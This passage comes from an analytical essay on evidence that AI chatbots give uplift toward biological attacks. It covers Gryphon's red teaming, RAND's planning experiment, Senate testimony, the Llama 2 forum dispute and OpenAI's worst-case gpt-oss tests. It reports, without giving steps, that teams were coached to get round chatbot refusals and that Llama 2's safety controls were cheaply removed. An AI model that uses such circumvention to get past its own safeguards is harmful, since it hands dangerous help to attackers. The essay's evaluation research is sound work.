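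Casagrande wrote that the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer the questions, which may mean that the difference was large or only that it was statistically significant. With 10,000 attempts per model, a gap between 50 and 51.5 per cent would pass the usual statistical test. He very likely meant a large difference, since he also wrote that a study done a year earlier would probably have found a low risk because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts. But without the scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the models had improved from, say, 5 per cent to 50 or from 40 to 50.

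### Casagrande's forecast

From this comparison, Casagrande concluded that the next generation of models would make fewer mistakes and invent fewer answers, and that it might arrive as soon as 2024. He stated the forecast in weaker and stronger forms within two pages. In one passage, he wrote that models that could truly aid misuse "might already be available" a year later. In another, he wrote that models made too many errors to help plan a scientific project with many steps, and that "unless prevented, next year's models will not have this shortcoming".

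Casagrande's evidence supports the direction of the forecast better than its date. Gryphon compared versions of the same models on the same questions, which is more direct evidence than Amodei's argument from chips and algorithms, and the improvement it found was real unless the simulation was badly wrong. But Casagrande published neither the rate of improvement nor the level of accuracy that a long project requires, and both are needed to say when errors would become rare enough. As the table shows, a rise from 40 to 70 per cent on single questions would look like great progress but still leave a beginner with poor odds of success.

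The stronger claim seems to have been premature. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024 and rated it low risk for biological threats before adding safeguards. The best novice plan in Anthropic's study, from March 2025, still contained fatal mistakes, though some may have been the novice's own.

Casagrande predicted less than Amodei did, and by an earlier date. He predicted better answers and plans but did not predict that many more people would carry out attacks.

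### The missing comparison

Casagrande called it a "major shortcoming" that nobody had yet done a comparison large enough to establish how much, or in what way, language models could help someone misuse biology. The RAND experiment he described to the senators was small, and access to a model had not significantly improved the scientific side of the teams' plans.

Casagrande suggested that the models might have made too many errors, or that researchers unfamiliar with chatbots might have used them badly. If either explanation is right, the benefit should grow as models improve and people get used to them. Slides on the California State Assembly's website, from 2025 or later, list nearly the same two hypotheses as the main limits on misuse and describe both as likely. Casagrande did not discuss a less alarming explanation, that the teams with only the internet could already find most of what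 they needed. If that was the reason, better models would add less than he expected.

Casagrande thought that larger experiments would "definitively determine" whether AI lowered the barriers more than ordinary information technology. OpenAI published a larger study eight weeks later, but it found "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive.

OpenAI later worked with Gryphon to write questions and detailed marking guides for testing GPT-4o. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with the internet, with GPT-4o or with a special version that did not refuse. This design provided the baseline that Gryphon's red teaming had lacked, although it tested only written answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which still used questions designed with Gryphon, reported that models trained not to refuse seemed able to bring together relevant information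 across the whole process. Casagrande had written almost the same about the models of 2023, so this finding cannot show whether the models had improved.

### The box at the White House

Casagrande had given the same warning more dramatically eight months before the forum. In April 2023, according to Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), he carried a box of test tubes, filled on a chatbot's advice, into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held synthetic DNA, including ingredients that someone could use to make a deadly pathogen. He called it a stunt. The reporter, Riley Griffin, who had heard about it from officials in the room, said that Casagrande had "struck the imagination of Washington".

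Journalists have given different accounts of where the box's contents came from. Griffin described how Casagrande's team posed as bioterrorists and traced the story to Anthropic's decision to hire him to test Claude. Dance reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, which a colleague Dance did not name took to the meeting. The accounts are consistent if Esvelt prepared the box and Casagrande carried it, which seems the most likely explanation. In that case the box did not come from Gryphon's tests and was not evidence about Claude.

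The box did show that an expert could get a correct list of materials from a chatbot in early 2023, and that someone could then buy them. It also showed a weakness in the sale of synthetic DNA, because suppliers vary in how carefully they check their customers, as Griffin noted.

The box could not show that a beginner would have managed the same. Esvelt was an expert, which puts him in the middle column of the table. Nobody had assembled the pieces, so the box did not test laboratory skill. The officials saw one success. They did not see the failed answers that Casagrande later described to the senators, or any comparison with a search engine. Bloomberg pointed out that much dangerous information was already in books and online, though some of the researchers Griffin interviewed were struck by how good the chatbot was at suggesting ideas.

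Esvelt's own evidence also suggests that the chatbot contributed little. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a Senate committee that thousands of skilled people could already make infectious viruses from commercially available DNA. People like him therefore did not need AI to do so. The important question was whether AI could enable anyone else to do it, and the box of test tubes did not help answer that.

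### Alexander Titus and the design tools

Another witness at the December forum, Alexander Titus, argued that chatbots and biological design tools carry different risks and that Congress should regulate them differently. Titus was a principal scientist at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and had previously been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023) said that chatbots give more people access to knowledge, while biological design tools are specialised programs that help scientists to engineer biological systems. His example of a design tool was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

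A chatbot mainly affects how many people can do things that experts already know how to do. A design tool could let experts make something new, which Titus called an "unknown unknown". Gryphon's method suits chatbots because a specialist can mark an answer as right or wrong. There are no known right answers for an organism that has never existed, so testing a design tool eventually requires laboratory work. Casagrande's finding that chatbots were making fewer errors therefore does not show how fast design tools were improving.

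Titus had talked to many of the people red-teaming chatbots, and every assessment he had seen indicated that the models could bring together information useful to an attacker. This supports Casagrande's main finding, though Gryphon may have been among the teams Titus consulted. Titus said he always asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. Casagrande told the same forum that day about a small comparison by RAND.

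Titus asked for three baselines:

- how easily people can find a chatbot's information on the open internet;
- how well AI systems can generate entirely new genetic sequences, as opposed to improving existing ones;
- whether sequences made by AI get past the screening at DNA suppliers more easily than sequences made by experts.

The last of these concerns the same weak point as the box. Someone still has to physically make a sequence, no matter who or what designed it, so checks on orders help against both kinds of tool.

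Titus also warned against acting too soon. He wrote that if fear led to needless limits on AI in biotechnology, people would die for lack of new medicines and go hungry because food production had stalled. This is a fair point, but he did not hold it to the standard he set for the biosecurity warnings. He did not estimate how much any given rule would slow drug development, and a rule about dangerous answers from chatbots might hardly affect it.

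Other specialists shared his concern about specialised tools. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had suggested to Semafor that a model tuned for biology could be riskier than a general chatbot, though he accepted that the physical work would remain very difficult. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange discussed an experiment published in September 2025. Scientists had used AI to write genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, then made some of these viruses and found that many were viable. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government evaluate design tools in their own right.

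The boundary between the two kinds of tool has since become less clear. Design tools have generally been safer in the hands of non-experts because they are hard to use. RAND researchers have warned that AI agents, meaning language models that can operate other software, may let people with little expertise use design tools successfully. RAND tested seven leading agents on choosing the right tool for a given task, and noted that such assessments are still scarce. If agents become good at choosing tools, separate rules for each kind would not cover the two used together.

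The senators may not have heard much of either argument. Schumer opened the session by giving each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state their probabilities of doom and of hope from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Miller lists nuclear and biological weapons among ten topics discussed but reports nothing that anyone said about them, and most of the participants she quotes talked about general AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was probably the only person there besides Casagrande who could have given the senators the scores.

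## RAND's testimony and RAND's own experiment, 2023–2024

The small experiment that Casagrande described to Schumer's forum tested a claim that a RAND scientist had already presented to the Senate as fact. RAND's witnesses raised engineered diseases with Congress at least three times in 2023, and the last witness made the strongest claim. RAND published the experiment's results four months after that testimony.

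### Matheny's warnings

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had previously run the agency that develops new technology for American intelligence. On 28 February 2023, in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), he said that new tools in synthetic biology could let a state, a group or one person construct viruses capable of killing many millions. Separately, he said that AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation on a new scale, but he did not connect AI with viruses.

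Eight days later, Matheny listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the dangers of AI in his testimony to the Senate homeland security committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity, because AI might help people design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". The Senate testimony was about AI alone, which may be why he now presented the biological threat as a danger of AI.

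Matheny cited sources for his statements about America's lead in AI, China's national strategy and military uses of AI, but not for his statement about pathogens. He gave no date and named no existing model. His warning was about designing pathogens, which is done with specialised tools, so red-team tests of chatbots could neither support nor refute it. The warning did not need much proof to justify investing in biodefence, which is also useful against natural outbreaks.

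### Alstott's stronger claim

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked on technology policy at the White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said existing models were "already capable of assisting" terrorists and other nonstate actors in thinking up, designing and carrying out a biological attack that would start a pandemic. He expected that, without safeguards, the barriers would keep falling until a lone actor could kill millions. He repeated these claims in nearly the same words in his spoken testimony, under oath.

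Two months earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that models filled in some of the steps, but unreliably, and that the serious danger was two to three years away. Alstott said that models could already help, including with carrying out an attack, the highest of the four levels of claim. He cited no study, and the only work in his footnotes is an earlier testimony by Matheny. RAND notes in a standard disclaimer that the opinions are the witness's own, but also that its witnesses "routinely draw on relevant research" done at RAND. A senator who read the disclaimer could reasonably have assumed that research supported Alstott's claim.

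"Assisting" is also a broad term, since a library or a search engine can assist an attacker too. Alstott did not compare the models with either, so his sentence could be true even if the models provided no uplift.

### The questions senators asked

Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat chairing the hearing, opened her questions with a researcher's claim, made at the closed forum six days earlier, that Meta's model had given his team instructions for a biological weapon. She asked Alstott whether bad actors might use AI this way. According to the hearing record (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023), he said there was a risk and that he and his colleagues were "in the process of identifying" its size. RAND was running a "bake off" between teams with and without AI models. "That experiment is not done," he said, and he could not comment on intermediate results.

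RAND was still measuring the help that Alstott had just described as real. The two statements are compatible, because a person can know that a model helps without knowing how much. But the experiment was meant to find out whether a model helped more than the internet did, and he did not yet have a result. Hassan asked what could reduce the risk and then turned to fentanyl. No one asked Alstott what he had based his written sentence on.

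Dewey Murdick, another witness, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had said in his opening remarks that chatbots might matter less than people feared because the information barrier was "already extremely low". He thought that screening DNA orders and managing genomic data better probably deserved higher priority. Alstott later told Hassan the opposite, that information had been the last barrier to biological weapons, whereas someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material.

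A chatbot that supplies information would add little if Murdick was right, but could remove the main obstacle if Alstott was. Staff at the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had the protocols and still needed years of help, which fits poorly with Alstott's view and suggests that skill is scarcer than information. No senator asked the two men to resolve their disagreement. In practice they were closer than they sounded, since two of Alstott's six recommendations concerned checks on the customers and orders of gene-synthesis companies.

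Towards the end, Alstott said that nonstate actors had tried to use biological weapons of strategic scale, and that there had been "fairly recent close-ish calls within the classified record". He was speaking of terrorism in general, and nothing in the exchange suggests that AI had played a part in those cases, though a listener could easily have assumed it had. Hassan asked no follow-up in public.

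The senators gave the evidence little scrutiny, partly because they were trying to work out what to do. Mitt Romney of Utah, the senior Republican, said that he understood perhaps half of the recommendations and that the hearing had not calmed his nerves. Hassan kept the record open until 4 October. RAND announced an interim report on the experiment in its newsletter of 17 October, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). There RAND called the study preliminary and warned that attacks that had once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. The interim report set out the research design, and the full comparison came in January.

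### How the experiment worked

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the final results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Their 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three. Each team played a group of attackers and wrote a plan on paper, without doing any laboratory work.

Twelve of the teams formed the main comparison. The researchers wrote four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not identify either model. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models. Each person could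 work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The teams could not use printed books, foreign-language sources or the dark web. Those with a chatbot received a two-page guide that included advice on getting round its refusals.

The other three teams all had a chatbot and worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The researchers added the last team, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, after they saw the ordinary teams struggling to get useful answers.

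Eight judges, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless). Two of the judges worked at RAND and two at Gryphon. They submitted initial scores, then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer explained their reasons first and the highest scorer second, and everyone scored again after discussion. Mouton and colleagues do not mention hiding from the judges which teams had used a model.

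Each plan received a biological score and an operational score. The main measure, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores differ. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. This measure makes sense because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work.

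### The results

The table gives the average scores of the twelve main teams. The last row shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the eight teams with a model and the four without.

| Teams | Biological score | Operational score | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
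| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| Both model groups (8 teams) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| Probability of such a gap by chance (p-value) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Plans made with a model scored slightly lower on average, by 0.22 points, and the difference was far from statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

The chat logs and interviews help to explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and most of its teams went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the time spent checking might cancel out the benefit. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with its model's help but received the lowest viability score of the twelve, which suggests that people's impressions of how much a chatbot helped them were a poor guide.

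The extra teams' results prove little. The two inexperienced teams ranked last and third from last among the fifteen, but no similar team worked without a model, so it is unclear whether the chatbot helped them. The team that specialised in getting round refusals had the highest score, 5.24, which Mouton and colleagues attributed to careful reading of published research, not to the chatbot. That team finished late, and only four judges marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind one of the main teams.

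### Casagrande's preliminary version

Casagrande's account of the experiment to senators on 6 December 2023 was more alarming than the results RAND released seven weeks later. He wrote that the teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", while the scientific side showed no significant difference.

The published figures support only the second half. The teams with a model led on operations by only 0.31 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. The lead came entirely from LLM A, whose teams beat the internet-only teams in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. LLM A's lead of 0.88 points has a p-value of 0.14, above the usual 0.05 threshold. It was also the best result of four comparisons, because the two models were each compared on biology and on operations, and one such lead in four is not surprising.

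Casagrande may have seen scores from before the judges' meeting, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. He did warn that the finding was preliminary because there were few teams.

LLM A's lead on operations, even if it was real, may not have come from the model's advice. The team that scored 1.25 for biology built its plan on confused or mistaken biological details and then put its effort into operations. A chatbot that refuses to discuss biology could also lead its users to focus on operations. Their operational scores would then rise while their biological scores fell, which is the pattern in the LLM A row.

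### What twelve teams can rule out

RAND's researchers detected no difference in viability between plans made with and without an AI model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's effect, calculated from the twelve published viability scores, runs from about minus 1.2 points to plus 0.8. The data are therefore consistent with a model that substantially worsened its users' plans, made no difference, or improved them by most of a point.

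Mouton and colleagues wrote that the study could have detected a change of about 1 point, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Both estimates look optimistic. Given how much the teams' scores varied, a true gain of 1 point would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.22 instead of 1 point would take roughly 20 times as many teams, or about 250.

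With so few teams, one unusual team can also change the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and it scored poorly. Without that scenario, the teams with a model would trail the internet-only teams by nearly 0.6 points instead of 0.22. The researchers concluded that who was in a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

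The study suggests that gains much above 0.8 points were unlikely for mixed teams of researchers using the safeguarded chatbots of summer 2023. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which still indicates several serious flaws. That is mildly reassuring about typical groups, but a successful attack would probably come from an unusually able one, and the average is weak evidence about such groups.

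The study does not show what models without safeguards could do, because the researchers did not test them, and it does not cover laboratory work. Anthropic's red-teamers sometimes got expert-level answers, but they used a less guarded version of the company's model, so their finding is compatible with RAND's that people planned no better with chatbots that often refused. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, also notes that no team had a model without the internet, so the results do not show how much a chatbot alone could help someone.

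That review lists RAND's study and OpenAI's 100-person trial as two findings of no statistically significant uplift. It also links Gryphon to both, so they are not fully independent. Gryphon supplied two-fifths of the participants and a quarter of the judges in RAND's study. Its own red-team work had pointed towards uplift, so its involvement is no reason to suspect bias towards a null result, but one consultancy's idea of a good plan probably influenced much of the early evidence.

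### Did RAND contradict its own witness?

The conclusions conflict. Alstott testified in September that existing models could already assist with the design and implementation of attacks. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such attacks lay beyond the "capability frontier" of that summer's models as "assistive tools". Alstott oversaw the portfolio that included their study, according to its acknowledgements.

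Taken literally, his sentence is consistent with the experiment, since the chatbots did give some teams usable information and he had never claimed that they did better than the internet. But senators were deciding whether AI had created a new danger, and only uplift mattered to that question. The best evidence available four months later on uplift in planning was RAND's experiment, which found none. The study did not test implementation, so it neither supported nor contradicted that part of his sentence. The evidence would have supported him if he had told the subcommittee that models could produce relevant information and that RAND was testing whether it made a difference, which is roughly what he said when Hassan asked.

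RAND then overstated its results in the other direction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a nonstate actor, and judged that this "may be an overstatement" because the exercise covered only planning. The sample size was another limitation. The full report is more careful. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they did not know whether the next generation of models would be capable enough to help plan an attack. Mouton made the same point about future models in a comment that the website DailyAI quoted.

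To show how far a plan is from an attack, the researchers also cited a terrorism database that records 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 over fifty years, about one in 5,800. The median death toll was zero. This record cannot show what AI will change, but it supports the researchers' suggestion that the task is too hard for most groups, with or without a chatbot.

### RAND's later work

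By late 2024 at least one RAND author, Greg McKelvey, was arguing that the danger was growing. With Pannu, Gebauer and two others, he wrote a comment in the journal *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024). The comment opens with tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, of whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive. RAND's exercise had not covered practical laboratory work.

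McKelvey and Roger Brent went further in June 2025 with *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a preprint that dismisses tacit knowledge as a barrier. The paper identifies "elements of success" in weapons development that a model can put into words. Brent and McKelvey examined Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased synthetic DNA. They called for better benchmarks but thought it might already be too late for useful ones. RAND published the final version on 31 December 2025 as "Expert Insights", whereas the null result had appeared as a research report.

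The paper does not overturn the 2024 study, which used older models and measured something different. Mouton and colleagues asked whether people did better with a model than with the internet, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's guidance was correct. Brent and McKelvey's finding is therefore evidence of what models know, not of uplift. One of the three models they tested was open-weight, so its maker could no longer withdraw it.

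The strongest replies to the paper address that gap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that instructions do not confer manual skill applies directly. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, one of the three models, as low risk for biological threats, partly on the basis of comparisons with people using the internet. A randomised trial with 153 novices, which began in the month the preprint appeared, found that language models did not significantly increase the number who completed a full sequence of laboratory tasks. Brent and McKelvey could answer that they were concerned with motivated attackers, who may be more persistent than volunteers. They would still need an experiment with such people, or a good proxy for them, to show that the models made the difference.

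RAND's more recent publications make narrower claims. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could manage first interactions with biological design tools, and recommended testing whether they can do design work. Ella Guest, who worked on the null study, was also one of the researchers on this one. In August 2026 RAND proposed nine strategies for reducing the risk. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarised RAND's position as being that the danger is potentially catastrophic but manageable, and comes from people who "could use AI to design and release" a weapon. In that wording, at least, RAND's view is closer to Matheny's in March 2023 than to Alstott's six months later.

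## The Llama 2 claim in a closed Senate forum, September 2023

The claim that Hassan put to Alstott came from Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. On 13 September 2023, at the first of Schumer's closed forums, Harris told senators that his team had obtained instructions for a biological weapon from Llama 2, which Meta had released two months earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that anyone could find such instructions on the internet.

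Their argument bears directly on Amodei's written forecast, because open-weight models come closest to meeting its condition of missing guardrails.

### Who remembered what

Most of what is known about the exchange comes from anonymous participants who spoke to reporters. The Washington Post described it first, in an article that the Press Herald reprinted. According to the Post, Harris said that his team had cheaply removed Llama 2's safety controls and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. The Post attributed its account of Zuckerberg's reply to two people familiar with the meeting, but the article does not make clear whether they were also the source for Harris's words.

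A second press account, published the following week, drew on two senators who had attended and one other person familiar with the forum. They said that Harris used anthrax as his example and described a detailed guide. Both senators remembered Zuckerberg replying that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube did not offer these guides and that, even if it did, they would be less detailed than Llama 2's help. Some of these people may also have spoken to the Post, so the two accounts together have three to five sources.

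Public material supports parts of the story. The episode notes for *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology podcast, mention what it felt like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Harris also accused Meta, in a statement to the Post, of having "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Meta declined to comment. An attendee told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg had raised the question of open and closed models (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). The exchange almost certainly happened, but nobody has confirmed the exact words, which matter because Zuckerberg's position is much easier to defend if he said "the internet" than if he said "YouTube".

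The format made the claim hard to test, since each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. One senator remembered the exchange as a rare moment that caught people's attention, but the discussion soon moved on to the next speaker. Hawley, who had questioned Amodei in July, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

### Knowledge against baseline

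Harris's claim concerned knowledge, the lowest of the four levels. Even at that level, someone with the right expertise would have had to check the instructions, and neither press report mentions such a check. A language model can write a confident, detailed guide that would not work. Two people familiar with Meta told the second report's journalists that they would expect such instructions from any large model that had not been specially restricted. Their comments make it more believable that Llama 2 answered, but do not show whether the answer was right.

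A complete and correct guide from Llama 2 would have been surprising, because Amodei had testified seven weeks earlier that the models Anthropic studied were still unreliable, and Llama 2 was generally weaker than the best closed models of 2023. A partly correct answer would have been less surprising, since Gryphon's testers found that models got almost every question right at least some of the time.

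Zuckerberg's reply was about what people could find without Llama 2. If the same instructions were easy to find, the model gave Harris's team no knowledge beyond what a search would have given them, so both men could have been right. The instructions would be worrying if they were both correct and hard to get elsewhere. In his answer about YouTube, Harris asserted that they were hard to get elsewhere, but neither report mentions a systematic search by him, Zuckerberg or anyone else.

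Before the forum, either man could have had a team put the same questions to Llama 2 and to volunteers with a search engine, then had specialists mark the answers without knowing where each came from. This rough comparison would have settled whether Llama 2 gave better information than people could find by searching, but not whether anyone could use that information. The Soviet difficulties at Stepnogorsk make anthrax a poor example for arguing that instructions are enough.

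In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) defended open models differently, arguing that Meta could make them safer through its choice of training data, red teaming and filters that cloud companies add to the versions "most people will actually use". Those measures protect ordinary users, but Harris was describing someone who sets out to avoid them. Zuckerberg's only defence against that person was that the information was already public. That defence weakens as models improve, because a better model is more likely to know or work out things that a search would not find.

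Zuckerberg also argued that open software is safer because many people can find its faults and share the fixes. This works for ordinary software, whose users want the fixes, but someone who wants a model for its dangerous answers can keep the old copy. Zuckerberg said that Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems came close to superintelligence, a much higher threshold than giving useful advice on making a weapon.

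### The argument over marginal risk

Five months later, 25 researchers led from Princeton and Stanford turned the baseline objection into a method. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. One of the researchers worked at Meta, and others came from organisations that host or promote open software, including GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Their method has six steps:

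1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Harris and Zuckerberg completed little of this analysis at the forum. Harris named a threat, and Zuckerberg answered the second step without giving evidence.

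Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. For biological weapons they chose a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, which found that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. They judged that it left out four of the six steps, including the existing risk and the evidence of added risk. They pointed out that the same information was available online, so the research literature now contained almost the same disagreement as the one between Harris and Zuckerberg. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

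Kapoor and colleagues supported their view on biology with RAND's experiment and OpenAI's 100-person trial, neither of which found that chatbots gave a significant advantage over the internet alone. RAND's result is weak support because its chatbots often refused to answer, and the fear about open models is that someone will use one that doesn't refuse. Their other objection, that information may not be the main barrier to an attack, does not depend on these studies.

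Seger and colleagues wanted more caution. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), they argued that developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, including models that could materially help with biological weapons. If a model posed a significant threat that the benefits of openness did not outweigh, they thought developers should by default look for other ways to share it.

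Both groups would let evidence about threats and benefits guide the decision. They mainly disagree about what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues give concrete reasons not to restrict open models without good evidence. For example, outside scientists need access to a model's parameters for much research on AI safety, and companies often retire closed models, which prevents others from repeating earlier experiments. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that a developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. A developer who wrongly holds back a harmless model can still release it later. This difference favours waiting when a model may be near a dangerous level, but it was a weak argument against releasing models like Llama 2, which nobody had shown to be close.

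### The American government decides to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" (a model's trained parameters), as quoted in the law firm Akin's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them.

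On biology, the agency largely sided with Zuckerberg. In *Public Safety*, the part of NTIA's report that covers weapons, officials wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over what people could find on the internet. They cited no study for this, and the footnote gives only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that Titus had mentioned to the senators. Earlier in the discussion, citing RAND's study, they wrote that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with that from closed models and search engines.

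RAND's small experiment did not detect an effect, but it could rule out little, so "unclear" was a better summary than the officials' statement that there was none.

Elsewhere, NTIA was more cautious, noting that users can remove safeguards from an open model more easily than they can evade those of a closed one, and can pass on altered copies without the developer's knowledge. It also considered biological design tools. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told the agency that, less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model of DNA, someone had trained it further on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision not to give an open model dangerous abilities is "far from final". Like the sceptics, NTIA also stressed that making a weapon takes expertise and equipment as well as information.

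The agency justified its recommendation mainly by the lack of evidence. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quoted it as admitting that it had "relatively little insight" into future models and that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA therefore wanted to collect evidence before restricting anything. Someone more concerned that a released model can't be recalled could have recommended delay given the same lack of evidence.

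The best argument for monitoring comes from one of the indicators that the agency proposed, the lag between when leading closed models gain an ability and when open ones do. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists measuring this lag among the recommendations. If closed models always gain abilities first, officials who saw one become dangerous would have the length of the lag to restrict open models or prepare other defences.

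The plan works only if the government can react within the lag. NTIA published its report nine months after the president's order, and a report is only the first step towards a restriction.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

After the forum in September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that some things were "totally fine open source" but that his company might not want to release others in future. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, after estimating how dangerous the larger one could become in the hands of a skilled, well-funded attacker.

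Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a version that OpenAI had made as capable as it could in biology. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, and with three open Chinese models. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the worst-case version scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

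SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the worst-case version did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. These results were slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. A model reaches High in biology when it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, beyond the help they could otherwise get. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even in the worst case.

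The definition of High concerns how much a model helps people, but the tests put sets of questions to models and involved no volunteers. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that its model knew no more than o3, but weaker evidence about how much it would help a novice. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build a version as strong as theirs. However, one skilled person could build such a version and share it with novices.

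Amodei's condition about guardrails mattered greatly on one set of written questions from Gryphon. The ordinary gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the human experts. Testing only the released version would have given a very misleading picture of what users could obtain from the model.

The results also bear on leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, one of the few safeguards that might survive its release. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of certain biological data. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose biological data had not been halved. Removing nearly all of the data might still weaken the model, but it could also make it less useful to ordinary biologists.

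### When the baseline is another open model

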